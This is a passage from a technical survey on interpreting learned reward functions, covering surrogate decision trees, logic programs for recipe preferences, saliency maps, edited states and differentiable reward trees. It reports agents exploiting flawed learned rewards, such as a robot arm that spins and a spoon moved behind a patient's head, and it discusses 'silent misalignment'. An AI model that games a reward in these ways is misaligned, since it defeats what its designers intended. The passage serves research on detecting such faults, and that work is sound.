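Russell and Santos also used a short list of features as their explanation in *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019). According to Michaud and colleagues, Russell and Santos fitted decision trees to a given reward function and then ranked its features twice, using Gini importance for the whole set of states and LIME for a single state. They argued that if the two rankings correlate well, a reader can trust those features as an explanation of the reward. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) also describes their method as a simple global model combined with LIME.

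### Ranking features twice

Gini importance measures how much a feature helps a tree separate its inputs. To calculate it, the analyst adds up the drops in the reward's variance at every split on that feature, weighting each drop by the share of inputs that reach the split, and divides by the total for all features. The name comes from the Gini index, which replaces variance when a tree sorts inputs into classes.

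A delivery robot's reward might be the sum of three parts: 2 if it has delivered its parcel, −8 if it has hit something, and −1 if it is in the rain. If the three conditions occur independently, a condition that changes the reward by $e$ and holds in a share $q$ of the sampled states adds $e^2q(1-q)$ to the reward's variance, and a fully grown tree attributes exactly that amount to the condition.

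| Feature | Effect on reward | Share of states | Gini importance | LIME weight, all three present | LIME weight, no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +2 | 0.5 | 0.53 | +2 | +2 |
| Collision | −8 | 0.01 | 0.34 | −8 | 0 |
| Rain | −1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | −1 | −1 |

Spearman's coefficient is a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. With $n$ features and a difference of $d_i$ between the two ranks of feature $i$, it is

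$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In the state with all three conditions, LIME puts collision ahead of delivery, while Gini importance has them the other way round. Two features differ by one place each, so $\rho=1-12/24=0.5$. In the state without a collision, LIME puts collision last because there is nothing to switch off, and $\rho$ is 0.5 again.

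All of these rankings are correct, so a low correlation is not evidence of a bad explanation. Gini importance depends on how often a feature varies, so it ranks a rare disaster lower, while LIME depends on what is present in one state. A high correlation also means little with so few features, because one random ordering in six would match perfectly.

Even the global ranking can change with the stage of a task. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) computes the same importance scores for ensembles of trees that choose an agent's actions. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the pole's angular velocity ranked highest throughout, but the cart's position mattered at the start of an episode and then became less important. In a task with a two-link arm, the two joint velocities ranked highest at every stage. These trees output actions, not rewards,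 but a ranking for a reward would also depend on which part of the episode the states came from.

### When agreement is informative

The rule works best when two features always occur together in the data. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which the driver stops for a person walking dogs. Dogs seldom cross a road alone, so the recordings may not include that case, and several reward functions then fit the recordings equally well. Suppose the recordings contain only empty roads and people with dogs, and a reward network has learned to reward stopping for dogs, with or without a person. A tree can split on either feature equally well. If it splits on the person, Gini importance ranks the person first, but LIME ranks the dogs first because it removes the person and the dogs separately, so the analyst can notice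 the conflict. If the tree splits on the dogs, the rankings agree and describe the network correctly, and a reader can see that it has learned the wrong cue.

LIME succeeds here only if it queries the network itself. If the analyst instead runs LIME on a tree that splits on the person, both methods describe the tree and agree on the wrong feature.

The rule also fails when neither method samples the inputs that matter. For the lamp reward, a tree fitted to the training states and a LIME fit that stays within those states both give brightness no importance. The two rankings agree perfectly, but neither reveals the exploit, so their agreement is evidence only about the inputs that the methods sampled.

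An analyst should therefore check the tree's fidelity before comparing any rankings. *Explainable Multi-class Classification of the CAMH COVID-19 Mental Health Data* (2021) compares LIME with Gini importance on a classification task. It tests LIME for soundness but exempts Gini importance because it comes from the model's own structure. That exemption makes sense when the tree is the model in use, but when the tree imitates a reward network, its Gini importance describes the network only as well as the tree imitates it.

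### Failures that a tree leaves out

Even a tree with high fidelity may leave out the network's faults, which is Michaud and colleagues' objection to simplified copies. Suppose the delivery robot's network has learned the reward above, along with a fault that adds 20 whenever a certain reflective sticker is in view, as it is in 1 of every 10,000 sampled states. The fault contributes 0.04 to a total variance of 1.92. A tree that ignores the sticker still accounts for 98% of the variance, yet an agent trained on the network would earn more reward by staying in front of the sticker. Serious faults are likely to be rare in the sample, since people comparing clips would probably have noticed a common one.

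The best defense of surrogates is that a tree predicts a number for every input, so an analyst can search for the input where it is most wrong. A saliency map of one frame makes no prediction about the next frame, so it can't be refuted in this way. The robot's tree never predicts more than 2, while the network returns up to 22 when the sticker is in view. A search for the largest gap between them would lead to the sticker, because the tree already accounts for the ordinary rewards. This search is practical when the inputs are a few named quantities, but with raw pixels it would probably find frames that no camera could record.

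*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* simplifies a reward function without imitating it. Potential shaping preserves the ordering of policies, so the method searches for a shaped version of the reward that is easier to read. For example, suppose a network gives a robot a reward of 10 for reaching a goal, plus 1 for each step towards it and minus 1 for each step away. Without discounting, shaping with the potential $\Phi(s)=$ "steps left to the goal" cancels the rewards for movement and leaves only the 10 for arriving. A faulty bonus for every step spent in front of a sticker would remain, because the robot's potential does not change while it stands still.

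Reward trees also avoid imitation, and *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) found them competitive with neural networks though not quite as good.

### Logic programs that imitate a person's taste

Fossemò and colleagues measured the fidelity of local and global explanations of networks that predict which of two recipes a person would prefer. These networks are not quite learned reward functions, because they output a preference between two recipes rather than a score for each, but they learn from comparisons in the same way.

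The data are rankings of 100 popular recipes from an Italian cookery website. Each of 54 people ranked 21 of the recipes in three overlapping lists of ten. This gave 210 pairs per person, and the researchers labelled about 17% of pairs "uncertain" because the lists did not show which recipe the person preferred. They trained a separate network for each person, and the networks predicted the correct answer (first recipe, second recipe or uncertain) for an average of 83% of held-out pairs. They then tried to explain only the ten most accurate networks, so the results describe favourable cases.

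To produce the explanations, the researchers gave the logic-learning system ILASP the recipes' features, a list of permitted rule forms, and pairs of recipes labelled with the network's outputs. ILASP searches for the set of rules that minimises the rules' total length plus a penalty for every pair they get wrong. The researchers allowed at most five rules. Each rule penalises or favours a recipe in proportion to one feature, such as the amount of meat, and has a priority level. The learned program compares two recipes at the highest level first and goes down a level only if they tie. In one example, the rules from highest to lowest priority penalise dairy in first courses, penalise stewing, and favour difficulty, meat and vegetables. If neither recipe is a first course with dairy, the one with less stewing ranks higher, however much meat the other contains.

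Fossemò and colleagues fitted each global program to random pairs of recipes and tested it on 105 different pairs. For local programs, they drew 100 pairs as queries and made copies of each with random noise added to the features. They fitted one program to each query's copies, weighting the copies by their distance from the query, and tested it only on that query. In the runs below, each program had 105 training pairs and could use only features that weigh heavily in the main patterns of variation among the recipes.

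| Program | Standard deviation of the noise | Fidelity | Average number of rules | Match with the person's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | none | 73.7% | 4.9 | 61.0% |
| Local | 1 | 65.8% | 2.6 | 62.0% |
| Local | 0.1 | 86.1% | 1.4 | 64.1% |
| Local | 0.01 | 96.8% | 1.1 | 58.8% |
| Local | 0.001 | 98.1% | 1.0 | 58.1% |

The last column uses the ratings from 1 to 10 that people gave ingredients and cooking methods in the same questionnaire where they ranked the recipes. The researchers rebuilt each program with weights and priorities taken from those ratings, and counted how often the original and rebuilt versions gave the same verdict.

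The global program differs from the network on about a quarter of pairs, even though it is more than three times as long as a typical local program at a noise level of 0.1. More data did not reliably help, and fidelity fell to 65.8% with 190 training pairs instead of 105. The researchers found that the larger sample happened to be less like the network's training data, and suggested that the network's predictions on unfamiliar pairs were less consistent. Across all sample sizes and ways of choosing features, global fidelity stayed between about 65% and 74%.

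Part of the shortfall comes from the form of the program. The network compares each pair separately, so it could prefer a risotto to a stew, the stew to a pie, and the pie to the risotto. A program can't produce such a cycle because it gives each recipe its own costs. A reward network can't either, because it scores each clip before comparing them, so this obstacle would disappear if the method were applied to rewards. Ties are also a difficulty, because a program returns "uncertain" only if two recipes have equal costs at every level, which seldom happens when several rules apply. The global program's precision and recall against the network were only 42% and 47%. Fossemò and colleagues link the low scores in their results to uncertain pairs being relatively scarce.

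### Why the local scores are higher

The local programs have an easier task. With very small noise, over 90% of a query's altered copies can have the same verdict, so a single rule that favours the right recipe is enough. If the network ranks a meat stew above a salad, the rules "more meat is better", "more stewing is better" and "fewer vegetables are better" could all reproduce the verdict. A program with 98% fidelity therefore almost always picks the same recipe as the network, but it may use different criteria. The programs also match people's own ratings least well at this level of noise, and Fossemò and colleagues suspect that such small neighbourhoods lead to overfitting. They chose a noise level of 0.1 for their further local tests.

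At the other extreme, a standard deviation of 1 is as large as the normal spread of a feature across the recipes, so the neighbourhood covers much of the space and the local advantage disappears. Fidelity also depended on the choice of features. At a noise level of 0.1, it was 80% with all the features available, 86% with the narrow selection used in the table, and 94% with a wider one.

The local scores also leave out the 5–10% of queries for which ILASP returned an empty program, which happened when nearly all the altered copies were uncertain. It is unclear whether this omission raises or lowers the scores. If every empty program counted as an error, 98% would fall to between 88% and 93%. But an empty program ranks all recipes equally, which the study counts as "uncertain", and the network's output was probably also "uncertain" for many of those queries.

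A global program applies to any pair, so it takes less time than local programs when someone wants many explanations. With 190 training pairs, finding a global program took 6,802 seconds on average, against 402 seconds for each local program at a noise level of 0.1, so the global program saves time once someone wants at least 17 explanations. Fossemò and colleagues conclude that the global approach is more efficient and the local one more effective. The evidence that the local approach is more effective is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the two kinds of program were tested differently. Running the global program on the same 100 queries would have allowed a direct comparison. The study also doesn't report how often a local program favours an ingredient that the same person's global program penalises, which is the kind of conflict that Russell and Santos proposed to look for.

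In a further experiment, Fossemò and colleagues trained ILASP directly on people's choices, without the network. Five-rule programs predicted 77.5% of held-out pairs, compared with an average of 82.7% for the networks. The true gap may be larger, because the networks' average covers all users, while the study focused on the ten whose networks did best. The search took about 43 hours on average. But since these programs don't imitate a network, a reader can see exactly what they reward without having to account for imitation error.

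## Saliency maps and edited states in a gridworld and in Atari games

Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps to form hypotheses about reward networks, then tested those hypotheses by editing states. They applied this method to small gridworlds and two Atari games, where the true reward is available for checking. They trained each network by regression to match the true reward on transitions from an expert policy.

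Learning a reward this way is easier than learning it from people, whose comparisons are noisy and often biased. The researchers were therefore struck that the networks still computed their rewards in unexpected ways.

### A reward for the missing goal

In the CoinFlipGoal environment, an agent moves around a grid. At the start of each episode, a goal block appears at random in either the top left or the bottom right. The agent earns 1 when it covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward network $R(s,s')$ takes two 11×11 greyscale images of the grid, the state $s$ before a move and the state $s'$ after it.

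The environment's code needs both images, $s$ and $s'$, to compute the reward. When the agent stands on the goal, it hides the goal from view, so $s'$ alone does not show where the goal was. The code finds the goal in $s$ and checks whether the agent covers that spot in $s'$. Michaud and colleagues computed the gradient of the network's reward with respect to every pixel of both images and displayed the results for six transitions. The gradients were far larger in $s'$ than in $s$. A network that followed the code's rule would have to respond to the goal's position in $s$, so this one had apparently learned a different rule.

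The researchers guessed that the network returned 0 if a goal was visible anywhere in $s'$ and 1 if none was. In CoinFlipGoal this rule works as well as the real one, because there is only one goal and the agent can make it disappear only by standing on it. More data from the same environment would not have distinguished the two rules.

The map was consistent with another guess, "return 1 if the agent is in either corner", which also ignores $s$. That guess would probably fit the recordings too, because an expert has no reason to walk to the corner without the goal. To find out what the network was doing, Michaud and colleagues built three transitions by hand. The table compares the results with the ordinary cases and with outputs from TwoGoals, a second environment with a goal in each corner.

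| Transition | Goals visible afterwards | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: agent reaches the goal | 0 | 1 | about 1 |
| Ordinary: agent is elsewhere | 1 | 0 | about 0 |
| Edit: no goal anywhere | 0 | 0 | about 1 |
| Edit: two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | 1 | about 0 |
| Edit: many goals, agent reaches one | many | 1 | strongly negative |
| TwoGoals: agent is elsewhere | 2 | 0 | slightly negative |

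The output follows the number of visible goals in every row and differs from the true reward in all three edits. The edit with two goals also rules out the corner rule, which would have returned 1. The edit with many goals produced an output below 0, which the original guess did not allow for. Michaud and colleagues therefore changed their description to say that the network returns negative reward for goals that are present, rather than positive reward for their absence.

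The map saved the researchers a good deal of searching by directing them to the half of the two images' 242 combined pixels that mattered. But they recognised the result as odd only because they knew how the code computed the reward, and an analyst has no such code for a task that nobody can specify. The edits added or removed goals in the environment as a whole, so they did not test the guess that $s$ has little influence, and the only evidence for it still comes from the gradients.

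Gradients suited this environment because each object is a single pixel. Michaud and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, Shapley values and two other attribution methods, but they performed poorly. For the first two, this is what one would expect from Bilodeau and colleagues' results.

### Wrong outputs and a good policy

The edits gave reason to expect that the network, which had learned its reward in CoinFlipGoal, would do badly in TwoGoals. With a second goal in view, its outputs were wrong nearly everywhere. It returned about 0 when the agent reached a goal, where the true reward is 1, and slightly less than 0 the rest of the time.

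Michaud and colleagues then trained agents in both environments with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), some on the true reward and some on the network's. The two groups achieved almost the same return, measured by the true reward, in both CoinFlipGoal and TwoGoals. The network's reward was distorted, but it was still higher for reaching a goal than for not reaching one, so the agents trained on it learned the right behaviour, much as they would with a shaped reward.

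The researchers also imagined an environment where the same network would fail because it contains an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. The learned reward would draw the agent to this object, and the agent would earn a true return of 0. If the episode continued afterwards, the network would presumably keep outputting about 1 at each step, since no goal would reappear.

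Nobody ran this experiment, but the researchers had already measured the reward in the state that such an object would create when they edited a state to have no goals. The edit did not show how an agent could reach that state. No action in CoinFlipGoal deletes a goal, so the fault is harmless there, but it would be disastrous in a world with the goal-deleting object. To predict exploitation, the researchers had to combine the result of the edit with an invented object that would let an agent delete goals.

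### The ball and the score display

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward network for each game. Each network took as input a stack of the four latest frames, shrunk to 84×84 greyscale pixels, and its training target was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise.

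Objects in these games cover many pixels, so the researchers switched from gradients to occlusion maps, blurring one region at a time. The technique comes from work on policies. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) compute half the squared change in the policy's output for each blurred point. With a single number such as a reward, squaring the change would not alter the ranking of regions but would make the strongest ones stand out more.

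In Breakout, the ball's position usually had the most influence on the reward, while in Seaquest it was the score display. The difference comes from when the games update the displayed score. When the player scores at step $t$, Seaquest updates the display immediately, so the newest of the four frames shows a different score from the frame before. A network can detect the point from this change without reading the digits. Breakout updates the display one step later, so the newest frame at step $t$ still shows the old score and the network has to infer the reward from the play. The reward is 0 if the ball is away from the bricks, and a point is likely if the ball is close to them and moving towards them.

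The maps implied that removing the display would disrupt the Seaquest network but not the Breakout network. Michaud and colleagues removed it and reran the same networks. The Breakout network still returned 0 or 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest network's outputs became much noisier, so the prediction about outputs was correct for both games.

Michaud and colleagues advise removing the score from Atari games before testing any reward learning method on them. Brown, Goo and colleagues had already done this in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) to stop their networks from relying on the digits. Their appendix also included occlusion maps of learned Atari rewards, published more than a year before Michaud and colleagues described their own work as the first of its kind.

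Their method, T-REX, learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. To make the saliency maps, they covered each 3×3 patch with the game's background colour and added up the changes in reward. With the score, the oxygen meter and similar displays hidden, the Seaquest network responded mainly to nearby enemies and the submarine. In Breakout, the network responded mostly to the remaining bricks and less to the ball, the reverse of what Michaud and colleagues found. The difference probably comes from the training data. Michaud and colleagues' network was trained to predict whether a point had just been scored, which depends on the ball, whereas T-REX was trained to rank whole stretches of play, which it can do using the number of bricks left.

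The maps may differ partly because they were made with different masks. A patch of background colour can remove a small ball, whereas blurring only smears it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of saliency maps for breast scans, lists the choice of replacement pixels among the design decisions that affect tests based on altered images.

A saliency map can show that a learned reward for Pong depends on the ball without showing whether it favours winning the point or keeping the rally going. Brown and colleagues thought their maps suggested that the networks had learned relevant features. Their Pong map fell mainly on the ball, with some weight on the paddles, which is where a person would look. But the learned reward favoured long games that ended without a clear win or loss, and the trained agent lost by two points on average. In Hero, a maze game, the network responded to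 the character and the walls around it, but the agent scored zero, against 13,235 for the best demonstration.

### Returns after training

For the Atari networks, Michaud and colleagues again trained agents with PPO for 10 million steps each. They trained the reward networks only on frames that included the score, then trained agents with and without the score on screen. All returns below are in true reward.

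| Game | Return when trained on the true reward | Return when trained on the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The last column fell slightly for Breakout and rose for Seaquest, although the occlusion maps suggested that it would hold steady for Breakout and collapse for Seaquest. The Seaquest map correctly identified the input whose removal would spoil the network's outputs, but an agent trained on those spoiled outputs still earned 540, about three quarters of what it earned with the score on screen.

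In Seaquest, the percentage rose from 41% to 58% because removing the display cost the agent trained on the true reward nearly half its return, while the agent trained on the learned reward lost only a quarter. Removing the display takes information away from the agent, so the rise doesn't mean that the learned reward improved. A better test would have hidden the score only from the reward network and left it visible to the agent. The table also gives only one return for each condition and no measure of variation between training runs, so the drop from 39% to 35% in Breakout could easily be chance.

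The Breakout rows contain a more troubling result. With the score shown, the reward network's outputs looked right and the saliency map highlighted the ball, as it should. Yet an agent trained on this learned reward earned only 39% of what an agent trained on the true reward did. One possible cause is the expert data. An agent early in training plays badly and meets situations that experts rarely reach, where the reward network may be unreliable. Maps and plots made from competent play would not reveal this. The agents may also have found ways to collect learned reward without scoring, and the experiments don't establish the cause.

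Michaud and colleagues conclude that their methods are conservative, meaning that they flag serious faults along with many differences that don't matter. The results from the gridworld and Seaquest support this, but those from Breakout suggest that the methods can also miss something that matters. The researchers warn that their methods could create a false sense of security. The evidence comes from a few simple environments with rewards of 0 and 1, where the network learned from the true reward.

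### Testing what people read into saliency maps

In the gridworld, the guess drawn from the map needed only a small correction after it was tested. People who explain trained agents with saliency maps rarely run such a test. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims were explanations of what the agent was doing, and only three came with any further experiment. Some could not have been tested. For example, it is hard to say what observation would count against the claim that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

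Atrey and colleagues propose writing each claim in a fixed form that can be shown to be false: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They test the claim by changing the state of the game and rendering the new image with the game itself. Blurring a patch, by contrast, produces an image that the game could never render, and a network's response to such an image may reveal little about how it plays. They used ToyBox, a version of Atari games in which the researcher can set the position of every object, and trained one type of agent on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They tested three popular interpretations with three kinds of saliency map.

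In Breakout, much of the saliency around a "tunnel", a gap through the bricks, depends on its position on the screen. Many people have taken this saliency to mean that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted all the bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the saliency should have moved with the gap, but it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle also did not produce a mirrored map.

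In Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes lowered the agent's reward, by different amounts, but the saliency of the display hardly changed. For saliency maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 across the four interventions. The maps correctly showed that the display mattered to the agent, but they did not show which changes to the display would do harm.

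The third reading was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues had formed this impression themselves by watching episodes. When they moved the enemies nearer and farther away, they found almost no correlation between distance and saliency for the same kind of map (−0.06 to 0.04).

These results concern policies. Claims about reward networks are easier to test in one respect, because they concern a single number and one edited input can refute them, whereas a claim about a policy has to connect an image to behaviour over many steps. The advice to edit the game rather than the pixels also applies to reward networks, except that an impossible state can still be informative. A gridworld without a goal is as impossible in CoinFlipGoal as a blurred frame is in Breakout, but it shows what the reward would be if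 a later environment made that state possible.

More recent work has found saliency maps more reliable when they are used to support modest claims. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up saliency over whole objects across 50 images and compare agents on the same images, so that an object's size or colour affects all the agents alike. Towards the end of training on Breakout, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. When they changed the colour of the bricks, the agents with high brick saliency lost nearly all their reward, and the others played as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which had little saliency, made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

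Here the map predicted a loss of performance, but the reward maps of Michaud and colleagues failed to do so. Changing a policy's output directly changes what the agent does, whereas changing a reward network's output affects behaviour only through training. Beylier and colleagues also claim less than the papers that Atrey and colleagues criticise. They infer that an agent depends on the bricks, but make no claim about what it has understood about them.

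However, a saliency map of the policy cannot replace one of the reward. In another experiment, Beylier and colleagues added a second ball to Pong that gave no reward. The trained agents' saliency still fell partly on this ball, and in a later test the agents still sometimes chased it. An analyst with only the policy's map might have concluded that the agents were rewarded for hitting both balls.

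### Saliency maps of rewards that led agents astray

In CoinFlipGoal, the reward was wrong but the policy was good. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the more dangerous case, in which a reward passes its tests but the policy trained on it fails. They learned rewards from 52,326 pairwise comparisons of trajectories, labelled using a known true reward instead of by people. The inputs were named quantities such as joint angles and distances.

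| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with a robot arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards were higher for these poor policies than for the good ones, so the training algorithm did not cause the failures. In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun, which received an average learned reward of 45.0, compared with only 3.4 for the policy that reached the target.

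Tien and colleagues followed Michaud and colleagues in plotting raw gradients, and added a second chart showing how widely each input varied over a trajectory. The spinning arm shows why both are necessary. The training data held a faint correlation between speed and reward, and the gradient of the reward with respect to the arm's angular velocity was positive but small, so a reader of the saliency map alone might have missed it. But the velocity ranged very widely once the arm was spinning, which amplified its effect on the reward. To a first approximation, an input can change the reward by its gradient times the amount the input can change. With invented numbers, a gradient of 0.1 on a velocity that can rise by 50 can change the reward by 5, while a gradient of 2 on a distance that can shrink by 0.2 can change it by only 0.4.

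The researchers checked this diagnosis by retraining without the joint angles, velocities and other inputs that the true reward doesn't use, and the reaching policy improved drastically. The same change didn't help with feeding, because the problem there was an input that the true reward does use, the gap between spoon and mouth. The learned reward depended on the signed gap rather than its size. In most of the training trajectories the spoon approached from the front, where the two are equivalent, so the agent learned that moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head was even better than reaching the mouth.

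The saliency map for feeding shows a nearly constant positive gradient for this gap, whereas the gradient of a correct reward would change sign as the spoon passed the mouth. This error is visible only in states where the spoon is behind the head. The maps included such states because Tien and colleagues drew them from the behaviour of the fully trained policy, so they explained the exploit only after the agent had found it. Maps of ordinary feeding would have looked correct, because the gradient has the right sign when the spoon is in front of the face. Editing one recorded state to put the spoon behind the patient's head, and checking whether the reward went up, could have exposed the fault before any policy was trained.

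## Decision-tree rewards for CartPole and Atari games

An analyst using edited states to expose the fault in the feeding reward would first have needed to think of putting the spoon behind the patient's head. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) looked for a way to see such faults without guessing where they are. They made the learned reward function a small decision tree, which a reader can inspect in full before any agent trains on it. They had offered preliminary evidence for the idea in *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*. The longer paper, last revised in October 2024, tests it on tasks ranging from balancing a pole to playing two Atari games.

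### A tree that gradient descent can train

An ordinary decision tree sends each input either left or right at every node. Gradient descent can't train such a tree, because a slight change to a threshold usually has no effect on the output. A differentiable decision tree replaces each switch with a probability. At node $i$, an input $x$ goes left with probability

$$p_i(x)=\sigma\bigl(\beta(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

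and otherwise goes right. The vector $w_i$ holds one weight per input, $b_i$ shifts the boundary between left and right, and $\beta$ sets how sharp the boundary is. As $\beta$ grows, the node behaves more and more like a switch.

The probability $P^\ell(x)$ of reaching leaf $\ell$ is the product of the probabilities along its path. A tree of depth $d$ has $2^d-1$ nodes and $2^d$ leaves, whose probabilities add up to 1. Each leaf also has its own weights $Q^\ell$ over a list of rewards $R$ that the developers supply. Kalra and Brown tried two kinds of list. For a *multi-class leaf*, the list contains every permitted reward, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. For an *interpolation leaf*, it contains only the lowest and highest, and the leaf can return any value between them. The tree's output is an average over all the leaves:

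$$r_\theta(x)=\sum_\ell P^\ell(x)\,(Q^\ell\cdot R).$$

Training adjusts all the weights together to lower the same Bradley–Terry loss used for a reward network, with $r_\theta(x)$ in place of the network's output. This tree can take raw pixels as input and keeps the same structure throughout training, whereas earlier reward trees relied on hand-chosen features and had to be regrown at each update.

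The average $r_\theta$, called the soft output, is hard to interpret because every leaf contributes to every reward. Kalra and Brown therefore also tested a single-leaf output, which returns only the reward of the most probable leaf, $\ell^*=\arg\max_\ell P^\ell(x)$. This reward is $Q^{\ell^*}\cdot R$ for an interpolation leaf and the reward with the largest weight for a multi-class leaf.

For example, suppose the leaves of a depth-2 tree return 1, 0, 0.2 and 0.8 from left to right. In some state, the probability of going left is 0.6 at the root, 0.9 at the left node and 0.2 at the right node. The leaf probabilities are then 0.54, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.32, so the soft output is 0.81 and the single-leaf output is 1. If a small change in the state lowers the root's probability to 0.4, the soft output falls to 0.77 and the single-leaf output falls to 0.8. The soft output gives an agent a gradual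 signal, while the single-leaf output stays constant within regions of the state space and jumps at their borders.

Even the single-leaf output can mislead someone who reads the tree from the top, following the more likely branch at each node. Suppose the root routes an input left with probability 0.55, the left node splits evenly, and the right node routes to one of its leaves with probability 0.9. The two left leaves then have a probability of 0.275 each, but the more likely right leaf has 0.405. The tree's output is therefore that right leaf, although the reader would have gone left at the root.

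Both difficulties shrink as the routing becomes sharper. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) converts soft trees that choose actions into hard ones, and recommends sharp routing at the end of training so that the converted tree still performs well. In *Differentiable Decision Tree via "ReLU+Argmin" Reformulation*, Mao, Ren and colleagues (2025) train hard-split trees by gradient descent, so each input has one path from the start. A reward tree trained this way would have no soft output that could differ from its hard output.

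### A missing boundary in CartPole

In CartPole, an agent moves a cart left and right along a track to balance a pole attached to it. The true reward is 1 for each step on which the pole is within 12° of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. Episodes normally end when either condition fails, but Kalra and Brown removed this rule because it would leak information about the true reward. Every episode therefore lasted 200 steps, for a maximum return of 200.

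The behaviour came from a policy that acted at random, and a program compared 2,000 pairs of 20-step clips by their true reward. Under random actions, the pole usually falls long before the cart leaves the permitted range. The true reward is already 0 by the time the cart leaves, so leaving doesn't affect the comparison. The labels were all correct but contained almost no information about the limit on the cart's position.

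The reward tree had three internal nodes and four leaves, and its inputs were the cart's position and the pole's angle. Because there are only two inputs, a heatmap can show a node's routing probability for every combination of them. A limit on the cart's position would appear as a boundary near 2.4 or −2.4. The heatmaps show that the tree gives a reward of 1 when the pole is close to upright, but none has a clear boundary on position.

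Kalra and Brown then used PPO to train agents on the tree, on a small reward network fitted to the same comparisons, and on the true reward. The cart started within 0.05 units of the centre in one setting and between 2.35 and 2.45, right at the limit, in the other. The table gives returns in true reward over ten training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

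| Reward used in training | Centre start, mean | Centre start, interquartile mean | Edge start, mean | Edge start, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 (28.1) | 200.0 | 8.8 (3.7) | 8.3 |
| Tree, single-leaf output | 200.0 (0.0) | 200.0 | 7.7 (2.1) | 7.9 |
| Network | 156.3 (59.0) | 179.5 | 20.7 (39.2) | 8.8 |
| True reward | 200.0 (0.0) | 200.0 | 172.0 (45.6) | 185.3 |

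Agents trained with the single-leaf tree performed perfectly when the cart started at the centre but earned almost nothing when it started at the edge, because they balanced the pole without keeping the cart in range. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, by analogy with a silent bug in a program. The learned reward is wrong, but the policy performs well under the training conditions, so watching it there doesn't reveal the error.

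The network did no better than the trees in either setting. Its lower return from the centre comes mainly from three of the ten runs, in which the agent seems to have forgotten what it had learned. Its mean of 20.7 from the edge reflects a few unusually good results, since its interquartile mean is close to the trees'.

The tree's small size may also explain the missing boundary. Each node draws one straight boundary, but the region where the true reward is 1 has four sides, two for the angle and two for the position. Three nodes can't enclose it exactly, even with perfect data. The network had no such limit and still failed from the edge, which suggests that the comparisons were the main problem. But when a tree this small is missing a condition, an analyst should try a larger tree before attributing this to the data.

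### What a saliency map would have shown

A saliency map of the network at a typical state would probably also have shown no response to the cart's position, but an analyst could have learned little from it. When the cart is near the centre and the pole is upright, small changes in position don't affect the true reward either, so the gradient is zero whether or not a reward includes the limit. As with the lamp reward, more maps of such states would show the same zero gradient. The tree's heatmaps cover all positions, so a reader can see that the limit is missing everywhere.

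The reader still has to know that position should matter. Someone who had never thought about position might notice a wrong boundary in a heatmap, but could easily overlook a missing one.

Kalra and Brown write that, with the network, they had to train agents before they could uncover the bias. For CartPole, this overstates the tree's advantage. The reward depends on only two inputs, so a plot of the network's output over position and angle would show the missing limit just as clearly. A single counterfactual edit would also reveal it, such as moving the cart to 3 while keeping the pole upright and checking whether the reward stays high. The experiment supports looking at the whole input space, which doesn't require a tree when there are two inputs.

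### Handwritten digits and deeper trees

Images have too many inputs for such a plot. Kalra and Brown next built grids in which each square is a 28×28 image of a handwritten digit from MNIST. The true reward for a square is its digit. The agent can move in four directions, and a move goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time. The smaller grid has 25 squares with digits from 0 to 3, and the larger has 100 squares with digits from 0 to 9. The table shows returns as a percentage of an optimal policy's return, averaged over 100 grids.

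| Reward | Digits 0–3, tree of depth 2 | Digits 0–9, tree of depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
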